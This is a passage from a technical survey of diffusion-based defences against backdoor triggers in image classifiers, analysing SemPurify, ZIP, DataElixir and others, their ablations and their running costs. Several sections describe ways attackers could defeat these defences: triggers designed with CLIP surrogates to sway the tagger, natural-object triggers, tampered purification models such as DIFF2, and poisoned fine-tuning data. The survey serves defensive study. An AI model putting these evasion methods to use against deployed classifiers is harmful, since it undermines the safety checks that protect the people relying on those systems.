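A blur can leave a diffusion model with too little information to recover the original detail. The model then generates detail that fits the blurred image but may belong to a different object. The same problem arises in restoring low-quality photographs. *SeeSR* (Wu, Yang et al., 2023) shows a badly degraded photograph of a ship that one restoration method turned into a fish and another, using an incorrect automatic caption, turned into a bird. If this happened in a backdoor defence, the classifier would still give the wrong answer, even if the trigger were gone.

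SemPurify, the defence of Yu and colleagues, extracts a description of the image before blurring it and uses the description to steer the restoration. It has three stages:

1. An image-tagging network produces a list of tags, such as "church" and "sky", and an embedding, a large set of numbers that encodes finer visual features.
2. A blur, as in ZIP, damages the trigger.
3. A text-to-image diffusion model generates a sharp image, guided by the blurred image, the tags and the embedding.

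### Tagging the image

An image classifier usually picks one label, whereas a tagger lists every label that applies, including objects, scenes, attributes and actions. SemPurify uses a tagger called the Recognize Anything Model (RAM), which Zhang, Huang and colleagues introduced in *Recognize Anything* (2023). To avoid labelling images by hand, they used software to extract tags from the captions of up to 14 million images. A preliminary model then added missing tags, and a cleaning step removed suspicious ones. The final vocabulary has 6,449 tags.

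RAM's encoder, a Swin Transformer network, turns the image into the embedding. A small tagging head then compares the embedding with a stored vector for each possible tag and keeps the tags that score above a threshold. The stored vectors come from CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text, so tags with similar meanings have similar vectors.

On a test set of 200 common categories, 78.8% of the tags that RAM assigned were correct, and it assigned 79.4% of the tags it should have. The embedding can compensate for some of the missing tags because no threshold applies to it. In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, the tags left out a vehicle's tyres, but the restored image still showed the tyres in detail.

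### Steering a frozen diffusion model

Stable Diffusion, the text-to-image model in SemPurify, adds and removes noise in a compressed version of the image. An encoder turns a 512×512 image into a 64×64 grid of features, and a decoder converts the denoised grid back into pixels.

Text guides the denoising through cross-attention:

output = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) · V

Q holds a query vector for each position in the image, K and V hold a key and a value vector for each word of the prompt, and d is the number of entries in each query and key vector. Each position's query is compared with every key, and the softmax turns the resulting scores into weights that add up to 1. If the prompt has only the words "church" and "sky", and a position scores 3 for "church" and 1 for "sky", it takes 88% of its text information from "church" and 12% from "sky". A list of tags can therefore influence different parts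 of the picture without stating any locations.

The blurred image enters through ControlNet, which Zhang, Rao and Agrawala (2023), in *Adding Conditional Control to Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, designed to make a text-to-image model follow a picture, such as a sketch or an edge map. They lock the weights of the original model and train a copy of its encoder blocks and middle block, which receives the guiding picture. For one block F with locked weights Θ and copied weights Θ_c, the output is

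y = F(x; Θ) + Z₂(F(x + Z₁(c); Θ_c))

Here x is the block's normal input, c is the encoded guiding picture, and Z₁ and Z₂ are small layers whose weights start at zero. The second term is therefore zero at the start of training, and the model behaves exactly as it did before. The copy's influence grows as training adjusts these weights, so random early values cannot damage the original model.

ControlNet guides the output but does not force it to match the picture. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Pixel-Aware Stable Diffusion for Realistic Image Super-Resolution and Personalized Stylization*, found that a restoration steered by ControlNet alone clearly differed in structure from the input. Unlike ZIP, SemPurify does not require the output to match the averages of the blurred image, so its diffusion model has more freedom both to remove what is left of the trigger and to change the object.

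The embedding enters through extra cross-attention layers placed after the text layers. These work the same way, except that their keys and values come from the embedding instead of words.

### Which parts were trained, and on what

Yu and colleagues took a trained restoration network that Wu and colleagues had built to sharpen photographs and used it unchanged.

| Component | Function in SemPurify | Training |
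|---|---|---|
| RAM | Produces the tags and the embedding | Captioned images, up to 14 million |
| Stable Diffusion 2-base | Generates the image | Billions of image–text pairs; frozen afterwards |
| ControlNet and its image encoder | Bring in the blurred image | LSDIR, a large set of photographs for restoration research, and 10,000 face photographs |
| Extra attention layers | Bring in the embedding | The same photographs as ControlNet |

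For each training example, Wu and colleagues damaged a sharp photograph with a random mix of operations such as blurring, adding noise and lowering the resolution. They then added diffusion noise to a compressed version of the sharp photograph and trained the new parts to predict that noise from the damaged photograph, the tags and the embedding. The network therefore learned to treat blur and random noise as damage to repair. This may be why SemPurify does well against Blended with a random pattern, since the remains of the pattern resemble that damage.

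They also changed the tagger, because RAM makes mistakes on damaged images. In the ship example, a tagger had returned "airplane", which distorted the restored ship. They fine-tuned RAM so that its output for a damaged photograph matched the original RAM's output for the sharp version. Yu and colleagues instead run the tagger on the image before blurring it. This should make the tags more accurate, but it also means the tagger's input contains the whole trigger.

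### Embedding alone, tags alone and both together

Yu and colleagues measured how much each kind of description contributes on Imagenette by removing one at a time. Each cell lists the results with only the embedding, only the tags, and both, in that order.

| Attack | CA (%) | ASR (%) | PA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 83.21 / 68.84 / 83.18 | 1.07 / 0.16 / 0.99 | 83.36 / 69.22 / 83.18 |
| Blended | 84.02 / 70.92 / 84.38 | 0.31 / 0.02 / 0.28 | 81.98 / 70.77 / 82.64 |
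| Semantic Blended | 73.42 / 56.78 / 79.36 | 6.96 / 0.31 / 6.11 | 72.58 / 60.22 / 77.65 |
| WaNet | 82.39 / 65.75 / 76.94 | 1.80 / 0.39 / 1.55 | 82.70 / 65.37 / 76.91 |

Tags alone give the lowest attack success rate for every trigger, but clean accuracy is 13 to 17 points lower than with the embedding alone. A tag such as "church" fits thousands of buildings, so the diffusion model can draw a church that the classifier doesn't recognise. Part of the loss may also come from the test, because the restoration network was trained with both descriptions, and Yu and colleagues do not say what they fed it in place of the missing one.

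Most of the benefit comes from the embedding. Adding the tags changes clean accuracy by less than half a point for BadNet and Blended. The tags clearly help only under Semantic Blended, where a faint cartoon covers the whole image and adding them raises PA from 72.58% to 77.65%.

Yu and colleagues attribute this gain to the trigger, saying that high-level descriptions give the restoration extra constraints when the trigger is itself a meaningful picture. But in the same test, the tags raised accuracy on clean images, which contain no cartoon, by 5.9 points, slightly more than on triggered ones, which suggests a different cause. SemPurify also processes clean images the same way whichever attack is tested, so the difference between the rows comes mainly from the backdoored classifiers. The Semantic Blended classifier seems unusually sensitive to small errors in restored images, and the tags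 reduce some of those errors.

Against WaNet, by contrast, adding the tags lowers clean accuracy by 5.5 points and PA by 5.8. However, the paper's main results give the full method a PA of 82.34% against WaNet on Imagenette, not the 76.91% in this table. The figures for the other three attacks match exactly. If the main results are right, the tags make almost no difference against WaNet. Yu and colleagues do not discuss this row.

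They also did not test the restoration network guided only by the blurred image, with no description of either kind. The table therefore cannot show how much accuracy comes from describing the image and how much from replacing ZIP's diffusion model with a network trained for restoration.

### Can the trigger return through the description?

The blur damages the trigger in the image given to the diffusion model. But the model also receives the tags and the embedding, which are computed from the original input with any trigger intact. SemPurify therefore works only if the tagger largely ignores the trigger.

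In one example, Yu and colleagues added a BadNet patch to a photograph of a church, which made the backdoored classifier answer "dog". The tagger's list for the triggered photograph gained "daylight" and "lead to" but did not include "dog". They state that the description stays largely stable under the attacks they tested, but give no figures for how often tags change or how far the embedding moves.

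The absence of "dog" is weak evidence, because nobody poisoned RAM's training data to make it associate the patch with dogs. The backdoor responds to the trigger pattern whether or not the picture contains a dog, so the danger is that the embedding preserves enough of the pattern for the diffusion model to redraw it.

The ablation suggests that this happens to some extent. For all four triggers, the ASR is higher with the embedding alone than with tags alone, and under Semantic Blended it rises from 0.31% to 6.96%. Ordinary mistakes probably don't explain the difference, because the classifier made many more of them with tags alone, yet almost never chose the target label. The embedding might encode the cartoon itself, or it might make the diffusion model follow the blurred image more closely, including the blurred cartoon. Computing the embedding from a clean copy of the photograph while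 leaving the trigger in the blurred copy would distinguish between these explanations. Yu and colleagues do not report such a test.

Reference-based super-resolution is a related kind of image restoration, in which a network sharpens a small image using a similar, more detailed one as a guide. *RefSR-Adv* (2026) describes an attack that degrades the output by changing only the guide. The attack was stronger when the two images were more alike. In SemPurify, the blurred image and the source of the embedding are the same photograph, so they are as alike as possible, but the networks differ and the comparison is only suggestive.

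None of the triggers in these tests was designed to influence the tagger. An attacker could design one, since RAM and the restoration network are both public. Published attacks already use the required methods:

- Li, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Backdoor Attacks for Deep Neural Networks in Real-world Scenarios*, used CLIP to compute backdoor triggers without access to the victim's full training set. RAM relies on CLIP for its tag vectors, and its encoder learned partly by imitating CLIP's image features, so a pattern that shifts CLIP's output may shift RAM's as well.
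- *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) reports a pattern computed with CLIP alone that misled many other networks, including Swin Transformers, the type that RAM uses as its encoder. The average success rate on CIFAR-10 was 96.51%.
- The trigger in *Narcissus* (2022) is built from features of the target class. If the target is "dog", the tagger might add that tag, and the diffusion model would then have a reason to draw one.

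A change in the embedding activates a backdoor only if the classifier responds to the image the diffusion model generates. An attacker could try to ensure this by running SemPurify on the poisoned images before training, so that the classifier learns the form the trigger takes after purification.

Some triggers would defeat the defence even if the tagger made no mistakes. *Natural Backdoor Datasets* (2022) shows that ordinary objects already present in public photo collections can serve as triggers. If the trigger is a pair of sunglasses, a good tagger will probably list "sunglasses" as part of the content to preserve, and the diffusion model will redraw them.

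Earlier work on adversarial perturbations gives some support for describing an image before purifying it. *Language Guided Adversarial Purification* (Singh and Subramanyam, 2023) steered a diffusion model with automatic captions. In one example, the classifier labelled an attacked photograph of a truck "ship", but the caption still mentioned a truck. The attacks targeted the classifier, not the captioner, so this evidence also leaves open whether captions would stay accurate if the captioner were attacked.

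Lei, Yam and colleagues (2024), in *Instant Adversarial Purification with Adversarial Consistency Distillation*, rejected text guidance because attackers can corrupt automatic captions. They used an edge map instead, computed by a fixed formula with no trained parts for an attacker to fool. On 500 ImageNet images, adding the map raised accuracy by 2 points on clean images and 0.8 points on attacked ones. Edge maps suit faint perturbations but are a poor choice against patch triggers, because the sharp edges of a bright patch would appear in the map.

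The defense also depends on the diffusion model being trustworthy. *Watch the Watcher! Backdoor Attacks on Security-Enhancing Diffusion Models* (2024) describes a purification model with a planted backdoor that caused 77.2% of triggered CIFAR-100 images to receive the target label.

A defender could reduce the trigger's influence through the description by tagging the blurred image instead of the original. Wu and colleagues have already fine-tuned a tagger for damaged images. The tags would probably be less accurate, though, since they report that even this tagger can assign wrong tags to heavily damaged images, and the diffusion model then draws the wrong objects.

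## How the diffusion model's training data limits the defence

Unsuitable training data, like wrong tags, can make a diffusion model draw the wrong object. However the restoration is guided, the model adds detail resembling the images it was trained on. All the diffusion defences therefore assume that an image's real content resembles the training images and that the trigger does not.

May and colleagues make a narrower assumption, that no image carrying the trigger was in the diffusion model's training data. This is usually true, but it doesn't ensure that the model will remove the trigger. For example, ordinary photographs contain many windows and price labels that resemble a plain white square, even if nobody has ever used that square as a trigger.

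The theories behind ZIP and SampDetox use the assumption in opposite ways. Shi and colleagues argue that a blurred trigger hardly changes ZIP's noise prediction because nothing like it occurs in natural images. For the same reason, the proof behind SampDetox assumes that the network predicts noise less accurately on a trigger. These claims seem to conflict, because with the same noise added, a prediction that hardly changes cannot be much less accurate. Both could still hold, since the claim for ZIP concerns a blurred trigger and mainly the early, noisy steps. But knowing that a network was trained on natural photographs is not enough to predict how it responds to something unlike them.

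### How rarity decides what survives

For an ideal denoiser, the assumption can be written as a formula. Suppose the trigger changes the image by d, and the triggered version is R times rarer than the clean one among pictures of the kind the network learned from. On average, the noisy image still favours the triggered version if

ā‖d‖² / (2(1 − ā)) > ln R

The left side is how much evidence for the trigger remains in the noisy pixels, measured by the same divergence as in the 3×3 patch calculation for DiffPure. The right side is the training data's contribution. The table gives the step at which the two sides are equal on the standard linear schedule. The patch shifts each of its 27 colour values by 1, and the icon shifts each of its 675 values by 0.5.

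| How rare the triggered version is | 3×3 patch | 15×15 icon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a trillion | step 200 | step 370 |
| 1 in a million | step 260 | step 440 |
| 1 in 100 | step 370 | step 540 |
| 1 in 10 | step 440 | step 600 |

A picture keeps about 80% of its contrast at step 200, half at step 370 and less than a quarter at step 540. Real networks only approximate the ideal denoiser, so the step numbers are a rough guide. Still, they show that an ordinary-looking trigger, such as a patch that one picture in 100 might contain, survives far more noise than a random mosaic.

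The denoiser can also remove genuine details that are rare in its training data, such as a scar on a face or an unusual marking on an animal. It replaces them at the same noise level as a trigger of equal size and rarity.

### Unfamiliar pictures

Sancdifi adds its strongest noise to the most salient pixels. Its main results come from diffusion models trained on each test set's clean images, but a zero-shot defender has no such model. May and colleagues also ran the BadNet test with a diffusion model trained on ImageNet, a much larger and more varied photo collection. The table compares the results with the two training sets, using a ResNet-50 classifier.

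| Test set | Diffusion model trained on | Loss of clean accuracy (points) | ASR (%) | Top-5 loss (points) | Top-5 ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 2 | 12 | 0 | 55 |
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | 8 | 17 | 0 | 59 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 | 10 | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| CIFAR-100 | ImageNet | 24 | 6 | 14 | 21 |

The diffusion model trained on ImageNet lowered clean accuracy and let more attacks through. Ordinary mistakes probably explain little of the rise in attack success rate, since the classifier's extra errors on CIFAR-100 would add well under one percentage point if they were spread evenly over the 99 wrong classes. More triggers must have survived, perhaps because ImageNet is more varied and contains more things that look like a small bright square.

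May and colleagues call the transfer notable because the BadNet attack succeeds every time without a defence. However, ShrinkPad, a simpler method, did better in the same tests. It lost 1 point of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 with an ASR of 11%, and 7 points on CIFAR-100 with an ASR of 1%. ShrinkPad fails with some other classifier designs, so these results do not make it the better defence in general. They do mean that much of Sancdifi's advantage on these images depended on having a matching diffusion model.

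The shift in this test was also mild. As May and colleagues point out, the CIFAR classes are subclasses of ImageNet classes, so the ImageNet model had trained on many images of frogs and trucks. The main mismatch may have been resolution, which is higher in ImageNet.

A defender with small images and a large public model can handle the difference in size in two ways:

- **Enlarging.** An enlarged object has a normal size, but the picture is much blurrier than the photographs the network learned from. When Sun and colleagues tested DiffPure this way, they found that the restored images did not always keep to the original content, and that the problem was worse for low-resolution images.
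- **Tiling.** Shi and colleagues suggest placing many small images side by side, so that 64 CIFAR images fill one 256×256 picture. Each image keeps its sharpness, but its object is tiny and the whole is a mosaic of unrelated scenes. They present tiling as a way to save time and do not compare its accuracy with enlarging.

A diffusion model's training can also be a poor match for face recognition. Sun and colleagues tested DiffPure with a general-purpose model from OpenAI on photographs of 170 people from the VGGFace2 collection. They suggest that accuracy on clean images was low because DiffPure altered facial features. A general-purpose model can draw a realistic nose, but it isn't trained to match that nose to the person in the picture. These changes matter less when the classifier doesn't need to identify the person. When Nie and colleagues tested a classifier that detects glasses in portraits,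 heavy noise did little harm.

Redrawing less of the picture limits the damage. BDMAE, a defence by Sun and colleagues, replaces only the areas it flags as suspicious. It fills them in with a masked autoencoder, a network trained to reconstruct hidden parts of ImageNet pictures. With the larger version of that network, BDMAE lost about 3 points of clean accuracy on VGGFace2.

The defence can lose considerable accuracy even on the kind of images its autoencoder was trained on. On 100 ImageNet classes, which fit that description, it lowered clean accuracy from 82.3% to 69.5%. Sun and colleagues note that restorations of larger images can differ considerably from the originals in background and detail, which raises the suspicion scores. The method may therefore redraw more of a busy photograph than of a portrait. Small errors are also more likely to change the predicted class when there are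 100 classes.

ZIP has the same weakness. Shi and colleagues warn that it may work less well on highly specific images outside the distribution of the diffusion model's training data. Their experiments hardly test this, because the most specialised images they used were traffic signs, which survive blurring well. Images whose class depends on fine texture would be a harder test.

One proposed remedy is to switch to a diffusion model that suits the images better, which works only if somebody has trained one and the defender can trust it. Another is to collect some of the specialised images and fine-tune the existing model on them. The defence is then no longer zero-shot, and the defender has to be sure the collected images are clean, because fine-tuning on images that contain the trigger would teach the model to reproduce it.

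A defender choosing between diffusion models can estimate an upper limit on the loss of clean accuracy from each one without labels. The loss cannot exceed the share of clean images whose predicted class changes after purification. Since most incoming images carry no trigger, the share of all incoming images whose predicted class changes is approximately this limit. This share does not measure how many triggers survive. A model that left every image unchanged would change no predictions, but it would also remove no triggers.

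### Triggers that look natural

An attacker can break the other half of the assumption by choosing a trigger that ordinary photographs often contain. This fits earlier results, in which SampDetox did poorly against a combination of two ordinary images and SemPurify's hardest trigger was a faint cartoon.

Sun and colleagues pasted 15×15 icons of everyday objects and social-media logos onto larger images, because such triggers would look more natural in practice than coloured squares. BDMAE looks for triggers using two scores. The image-based score marks areas where the restored picture differs from the original, so it relies on the autoencoder failing to recreate the trigger. The label-based score marks areas whose removal changes the classifier's prediction.

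On a set of ten ImageNet classes, nearly every icon attack succeeded without a defence. With the image-based score alone, the attack success rate was between 21% and 31% for the three icons, 44% for random coloured patches of 2×2 pixels, and 40% for those of 3×3 pixels. The icons were easier to remove, probably because they are larger and the difference is easier to detect.

Natural-looking triggers can still be a problem for diffusion defences. An icon may be a familiar object, but the corner of an unrelated photograph is an unfamiliar place for it. The autoencoder also fills in a hidden area from its surroundings, so it can't use the icon's own pixels to rebuild the icon. DiffPure, however, leaves a faded copy of the icon in the noisy image, and the denoiser can rebuild the complete icon from it.

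A blur can leave enough of an icon for the diffusion model to restore it. On VGGFace2, between 71% and almost 100% of icon attacks still worked after a 3×3 Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 1. ZIP's 4×4 pooling is stronger, but a 15×15 icon still covers about four blocks in each direction. A diffusion model that has to match those block averages could reconstruct something like the original icon.

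Using the classifier's predicted labels to find the trigger avoids the problem. With BDMAE's label-based score alone, the attack success rate for two of the icons fell to 1.6% and 0.7%. TRIM relies on the same signal, so neither method needs the trigger to look unusual.

When the trigger is a real object, such as a pair of sunglasses, no purifier that uses only the image can succeed, because an attacker and an ordinary customer wearing sunglasses produce the same kind of photograph. The attack can be detected only from the classifier's unusual output.

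### Trusting the diffusion model

*Watch the Watchers! On the Security Risks of Robustness-Enhancing Diffusion Models*, by Li, Pang and colleagues, describes DIFF2, the attack behind the backdoored purification model mentioned earlier. The attacker publishes a tampered diffusion model. The victim downloads it, checks that it works, and puts it in front of a classifier that the attacker has never seen.

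The trigger is a faint pattern covering the whole image, which can fool many ordinary classifiers by itself. An untampered diffusion model removes the trigger, while the tampered one preserves it and processes other images almost normally. The table compares the two models under attacks that aim for a chosen target label. CelebA is a dataset of celebrity portraits.

| Test set | Clean accuracy, honest model (%) | Clean accuracy, tampered model (%) | ASR, honest model (%) | ASR, tampered model (%) |
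|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.2 | 89.0 | 10.4 | 78.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 61.1 | 60.1 | 0.8 | 77.2 |
| CelebA | 75.4 | 75.3 | 18.7 | 62.1 |

The tampered model also kept most of its effectiveness against ordinary adversarial perturbations, with accuracy on perturbed CIFAR-10 images falling only from 86.3% to 84.5%. A customer who tests a downloaded purifier on clean and attacked images would therefore see little wrong.

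The attack worked poorly against a vision transformer when the attacker had designed the trigger with a different type of network. The attack success rate (ASR) on CIFAR-10 was 10.4%, about chance level, but rose to 36.5% when the design included a transformer.

Li, Pang and colleagues tested the tampered diffusion model only with a clean classifier, using adversarial purification with light noise of up to 125 steps. ZIP's blur might weaken such a faint pattern. Still, a supplier of both models could make the purifier preserve the classifier's trigger, which is a good reason to get the two from unrelated sources.

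An attacker can also poison the data used to fine-tune the diffusion model. Li, Pang and colleagues took an unpoisoned model and added triggered images to the CIFAR-10 data used to fine-tune it. When these made up 0.3% of the data, the classifier misclassified 41.5% of triggered images after purification, and at 1% it misclassified 74.9%. Clean accuracy stayed near 89%. The fine-tuning that Shi and colleagues recommend for specialised images therefore needs data from a source the defender can check.

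The simplest precaution is to download the model from its original developer and compare the file's cryptographic hash, a short code computed from its contents, with the one the developer published. A match shows that nobody altered the file on the way, but it can't rule out a dishonest developer or poisoned training data. Li, Pang and colleagues cite a news report of more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models, so copies uploaded by strangers are a real risk.

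They also propose a test of the model itself:

1. Add noise to clean images until almost nothing of them remains.
2. Let the diffusion model generate new images from the result.
3. Classify these images and compute the entropy of the predicted labels, which measures how evenly they are spread over the classes.

An untampered model should produce varied images, so their labels should have high entropy. A tampered model tends to generate images that contain its trigger, which pushes the labels towards one class and lowers the entropy. With ten classes, the maximum entropy is ln 10, or about 2.30. After some filtering of the measurements, a threshold of around 2.2 correctly separated 10 untampered models from 10 tampered ones.

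The test needs only the classifier's labels, so a black-box defender can run it. But because the threshold is so close to the maximum, a clean diffusion model passes only if it generates all ten classes about equally often. A general photo model placed in front of a traffic-sign classifier would not do that, so the defender would need a trusted model of the same kind for comparison.

The test also misses triggers that do not fool the classifier by themselves, as Li, Pang and colleagues acknowledge. When they built a tampered model around a plain 5×5 corner patch, 73.8% of attacks on CIFAR-10 succeeded. Clean accuracy fell from 89.2% to 80.6%, so an ordinary accuracy test might expose the tampering, but a zero-shot defender has no labelled images to run one.

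Other tools try to reconstruct a hidden trigger from the diffusion model. *A Dual-Purpose Framework for Backdoor Defense and Backdoor Amplification in Diffusion Models* (2025) presents PureDiffusion, which recovered difficult triggers more accurately than the earlier tools Elijah and TERD. The experiments used backdoors that make an image generator produce a particular target picture. DIFF2 has no single target picture, and Li, Pang and colleagues argue that this is one reason Elijah does not work against it. Whether PureDiffusion would do better against DIFF2 is an open question.

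A second, independently obtained diffusion model might offer more protection, because the untampered models in the table removed most of the triggers that the tampered ones preserved. A defender could purify each image with both models and treat differing classifier outputs as a warning. This would double the computation needed for purification, and ordinary restoration errors would also cause the outputs to differ.

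## Inference cost and purifying only suspected images

Purifying images with even one diffusion model makes classification much slower. In the BDFirewall paper, Li and colleagues estimate that SampDetox makes inference more than 1,000 times slower and call the method impractical for real-time use.

### Where the time goes

Denoising takes almost all the running time, with one pass through the network for each reverse step. For a defence that visits every step, the running time grows in proportion to the noise level, so DiffPure takes three times as long at step 300 as at step 100.

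Some defences also query the suspect classifier many times per image. The table gives the amount of both kinds of work at the usual settings, excluding the final query that classifies the image. DataElixir, which tests each image for a trigger, is described below.

| Defence | Diffusion passes per image | Extra classifier queries |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure, step 100 | 100 | 0 |
| SampDetox, steps 20 and 120 | 140 | 0 |
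| Sancdifi, steps 300 and 100 | 400 | 2,000 |
| DataElixir, 5 rounds of 150 steps | 750 | 50 |
| ZIP, fast version | 20 | 0 |

ZIP starts from pure noise but needs the fewest passes, because DDIM sampling lets it jump 50 steps at a time. Visiting every step would take 1,000 passes. Long jumps are riskiest under heavy noise, where the network's estimate of the clean image is poor. The last stage of BDFirewall adds only a little noise and removes it with what Li and colleagues call a single-step diffusion model. They report that the whole system runs up to 111 times faster than the defences they compared it with.

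The time per pass depends on image size. A 256×256 image has 64 times as many pixels as a CIFAR-10 image, so if a defender enlarges a small image to suit a public diffusion model, each pass takes as long as it would for a large image.

Extra queries cost little if the classifier runs on the defender's own machine, but a paid service may charge for each one. For this reason, Li and colleagues designed BDFirewall to make no extra queries.

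### Tiling small images

For ZIP, Shi and colleagues suggest tiling 64 CIFAR-10 images into one picture, so that a single run of the reverse process purifies them all. This avoids most of the extra computation from enlarging each image. They measured a 33-fold speedup, about half the 64-fold speedup one might expect if each image otherwise needed its own full-size run.

They ran this test on a workstation with an RTX 3070, a consumer graphics card with 8 GB of memory. They report that purifying an image took less time than classifying it. However, they classified images one at a time, which uses a graphics card inefficiently, but purified dozens at once by tiling them into a single picture.

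Tiling increases the number of images a machine can process in an hour, but it doesn't shorten the wait for any one image. The defender also has to collect 64 images before starting. Tiling therefore suits a company sorting a photo archive overnight better than a car reading road signs. It doesn't help with images that already fill the diffusion model's input. Shi and colleagues note that a defender could shrink larger images to fit into a tile, but shrinking discards detail that the classifier may need.

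### Timings on larger images

In October 2026, Yu and colleagues timed six defences on 50 Imagenette images of 256×256 pixels, using one A100 data-centre graphics card. The last column converts their times into computing hours per million images.

| Defence | Seconds per image | Peak memory (MB) | Hours per million images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShrinkPad | 0.0047 | 101 | 1.3 |
| BDMAE | 0.21 | 452 | 58 |
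| SemPurify | 0.51 | 5,765 | 142 |
| ZIP | 1.04 | 1,579 | 290 |
| SampDetox | 12.21 | 1,737 | 3,393 |
| DataElixir | 15.29 | 1,632 | 4,248 |

ZIP takes about 1 second to purify one image, and SampDetox takes about 12 seconds. A car at 50 km/h travels about 14 metres in the first case and about 170 metres in the second, so neither method would be fast enough for a car's vision system to read a stop sign at close range.

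SemPurify has larger networks than ZIP but takes half as long, probably because Stable Diffusion denoises compressed features instead of pixels. SemPurify uses more than three times as much memory as any other defence in the table, but would still fit on the 8 GB card used in the ZIP experiments.

DataElixir's time is lower than its number of passes suggests. ZIP takes about 0.05 seconds per pass, and at that rate DataElixir's 750 passes would take 39 seconds. Yu and colleagues may have shortened the procedure or used a faster diffusion network.

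Shi and colleagues describe ZIP as three times faster than BDMAE, while Yu and colleagues found it five times slower. The main difference between their tests is image size. BDMAE, the masked-autoencoder defence of Sun and colleagues, resizes every image to 224×224 pixels, then restores it and queries the classifier many times, so a 32×32 image takes almost as long as a large one. ZIP can purify 64 small images at once but has to process 256×256 images one by one.

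Shi and colleagues do not say which version of ZIP they compared with BDMAE. If it was the tiled one, the two measurements are roughly compatible. Tiling made ZIP 33 times faster, so ZIP without tiling would have been about 11 times slower than BDMAE on their machine. The later result is in the same direction, and the different hardware could explain much of the remaining gap. If they timed ZIP without tiling, the two papers disagree.

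### What a detector in front of the purifier saves

When images arrive one at a time, Shi and colleagues suggest running a quick detector first and purifying only the images it flags. They used SCALE-UP, which checks whether the classifier keeps predicting the same label as the pixel values are scaled up. A backdoored classifier tends to keep predicting the target label for images containing the trigger, while its predictions for ordinary images vary more.

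If the detector takes time d, the purifier takes time P and the detector flags a share f of all images, the average time per image is

d + f · P

Shi and colleagues report that the detector made the defence 39 times faster on a stream with 5% triggered images. Even a perfect detector that took no time would make it only 20 times faster, because one image in 20 would still go to the purifier. To achieve a 39-fold gain alone, the detector would have to flag at most 2.6% of images, and so miss about half of the triggered ones. The other possibility is that the figure combines the detector with tiling, in which case the detector's own running time would account for most of the time that remains.

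A gate of this kind also changes accuracy, because whatever it passes, clean or triggered, reaches the classifier unaltered. If m is the share of triggered images missed, then

ASR with gate = m · ASR without defence + (1 − m) · ASR after purification

Clean accuracy is a similar average, weighted by the share of clean images that the detector wrongly flags. The table applies this to ZIP's results against Blended on Imagenette, assuming that the detector catches 90% of triggered images, wrongly flags 5% of clean ones, and makes mistakes independently of how hard an image is to classify.

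| | CA (%) | ASR (%) | PA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 86.14 | 99.85 | 10.19 |
| ZIP on every image | 81.42 | 8.35 | 78.36 |
| ZIP on flagged images only | 85.90 | 17.50 | 71.54 |

Purifying only the images that a detector flags recovers nearly all of the clean accuracy lost by purifying every image, but it doubles the attack success rate. When 5% of images contain triggers, the detector flags about 9% of all images, which cuts ZIP's average time per image from 1.04 seconds to about 0.10 seconds, plus the detector's own time.

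On these figures, the gate gives more correct answers overall unless about 40% or more of incoming images carry a trigger. But this count understates the harm from missed triggers, because an attacker can save the trigger for when a wrong answer matters. An attacker who finds a trigger that the detector consistently misses can also bypass the purifier.

### DataElixir: testing for a trigger with the diffusion model

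Zhou, Lv and colleagues (2023), in *DATAELIXIR*, use the diffusion model itself as the detector. They designed their method to clean a suspect training set before anyone relies on a model trained on it. The defender first trains a classifier on the data as they are, including any backdoor, and then does the following for each image:

1. Add noise up to step 150 and denoise, five times in succession.
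2. Keep the last ten images from each round, and have the classifier label all 50.
3. Count how often the second most common label appears. If it appears five times or more, mark the image as suspicious.
4. Otherwise, compare the classifier's consistent answer with the label in the dataset. If they match, treat the image as clean. If they differ, treat it as poisoned.

Suppose a picture of a bird contains a trigger and is labeled "airplane". The classifier predicts "airplane" while the trigger remains and "bird" once the diffusion model has removed it. If the first round removes the trigger, all 50 predictions may be "bird", which doesn't match the label in the dataset.

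Some clean images also change label because the diffusion model damages them. To separate these from real attacks, Zhou and colleagues group the flagged images by their label in the dataset. The target label should have far more flagged images than the others, and the classifier's predictions for them should be spread over many classes, since the attacker took the images from many classes. They then apply a standard outlier test with a threshold of 2. On poisoned versions of CIFAR-10, the true target label scored 5.43 on average, and the highest score among the other labels averaged 1.00.

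Only flagged images with the target label need replacing. For each, the defender picks a purified version that differs substantially from the original. If the classifier's answers were inconsistent, a new classifier trained on the cleaned data helps choose the correct label.

Across eight attacks on CIFAR-10, the method found 97.9% of the poisoned images and wrongly flagged 1.3% of the clean ones. Detection depends heavily on repeating the rounds of noising and denoising. When Zhou and colleagues ran only one round on each BadNet image, they found 40.5% of the poisoned images. That result is plausible given the earlier DiffPure results on CIFAR-10 at steps 100 and 200.

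The false alarm rate depends on the diffusion model. With a model trained on celebrity portraits, the share of clean CIFAR-10 images wrongly flagged rose from about 1% to between 3.5% and 6.8%, depending on the attack. Redrawing an animal badly can change the classifier's answer, just as removing a trigger does.

Missing a poisoned image does more damage in a training set than at inference, where it affects only one answer. A simpler version of the method, which took the most common of the 50 answers as the true label, found 89.5% of the poisoned images. The remaining 10.5% were enough to plant a backdoor that worked 63.6% of the time.

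Several parts of the method cannot be used on single images sent to a trained model. Such an image has no dataset label to compare with, the defender may lack a large collection of images from which to identify the target label, and a black-box defender cannot retrain the classifier. Yu and colleagues tested DataElixir on incoming images without retraining. Clean accuracy barely changed, but 97% of Blended attacks on Imagenette still worked.

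This gate also saves little time, because the defender has to noise and denoise every image to find out whether it needs purifying. Zhou and colleagues report that this stage takes about 65% of the total running time. They note that the defender can split the work across several machines and that a training set needs cleaning only once. At the speed that Yu and colleagues measured, the 9,480 training images of Imagenette would take about 40 hours. An online service would spend the same time on each image for as long as it ran.

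### Lite-BD: replacing the diffusion model

A defender can also restore the image with a tool that needs less compute. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy offer a faster but less faithful setting of TRIM, which combines its diffusion-free filling with a lighter segmentation network. In *Lite-BD* (February 2026), Miah and Bi do not use diffusion at all. They object that diffusion defences are slow, may need a model trained for the task, rarely justify their choice of transformation, and overlook triggers hidden in particular spatial frequencies.

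To choose a transformation, they tried ten pairs of damage and repair on 100 CIFAR-10 images and their triggered copies, with five attacks. Halving the image's size and enlarging it again lowered the attack success rate most, followed by blurring and sharpening. Their defence has two stages:

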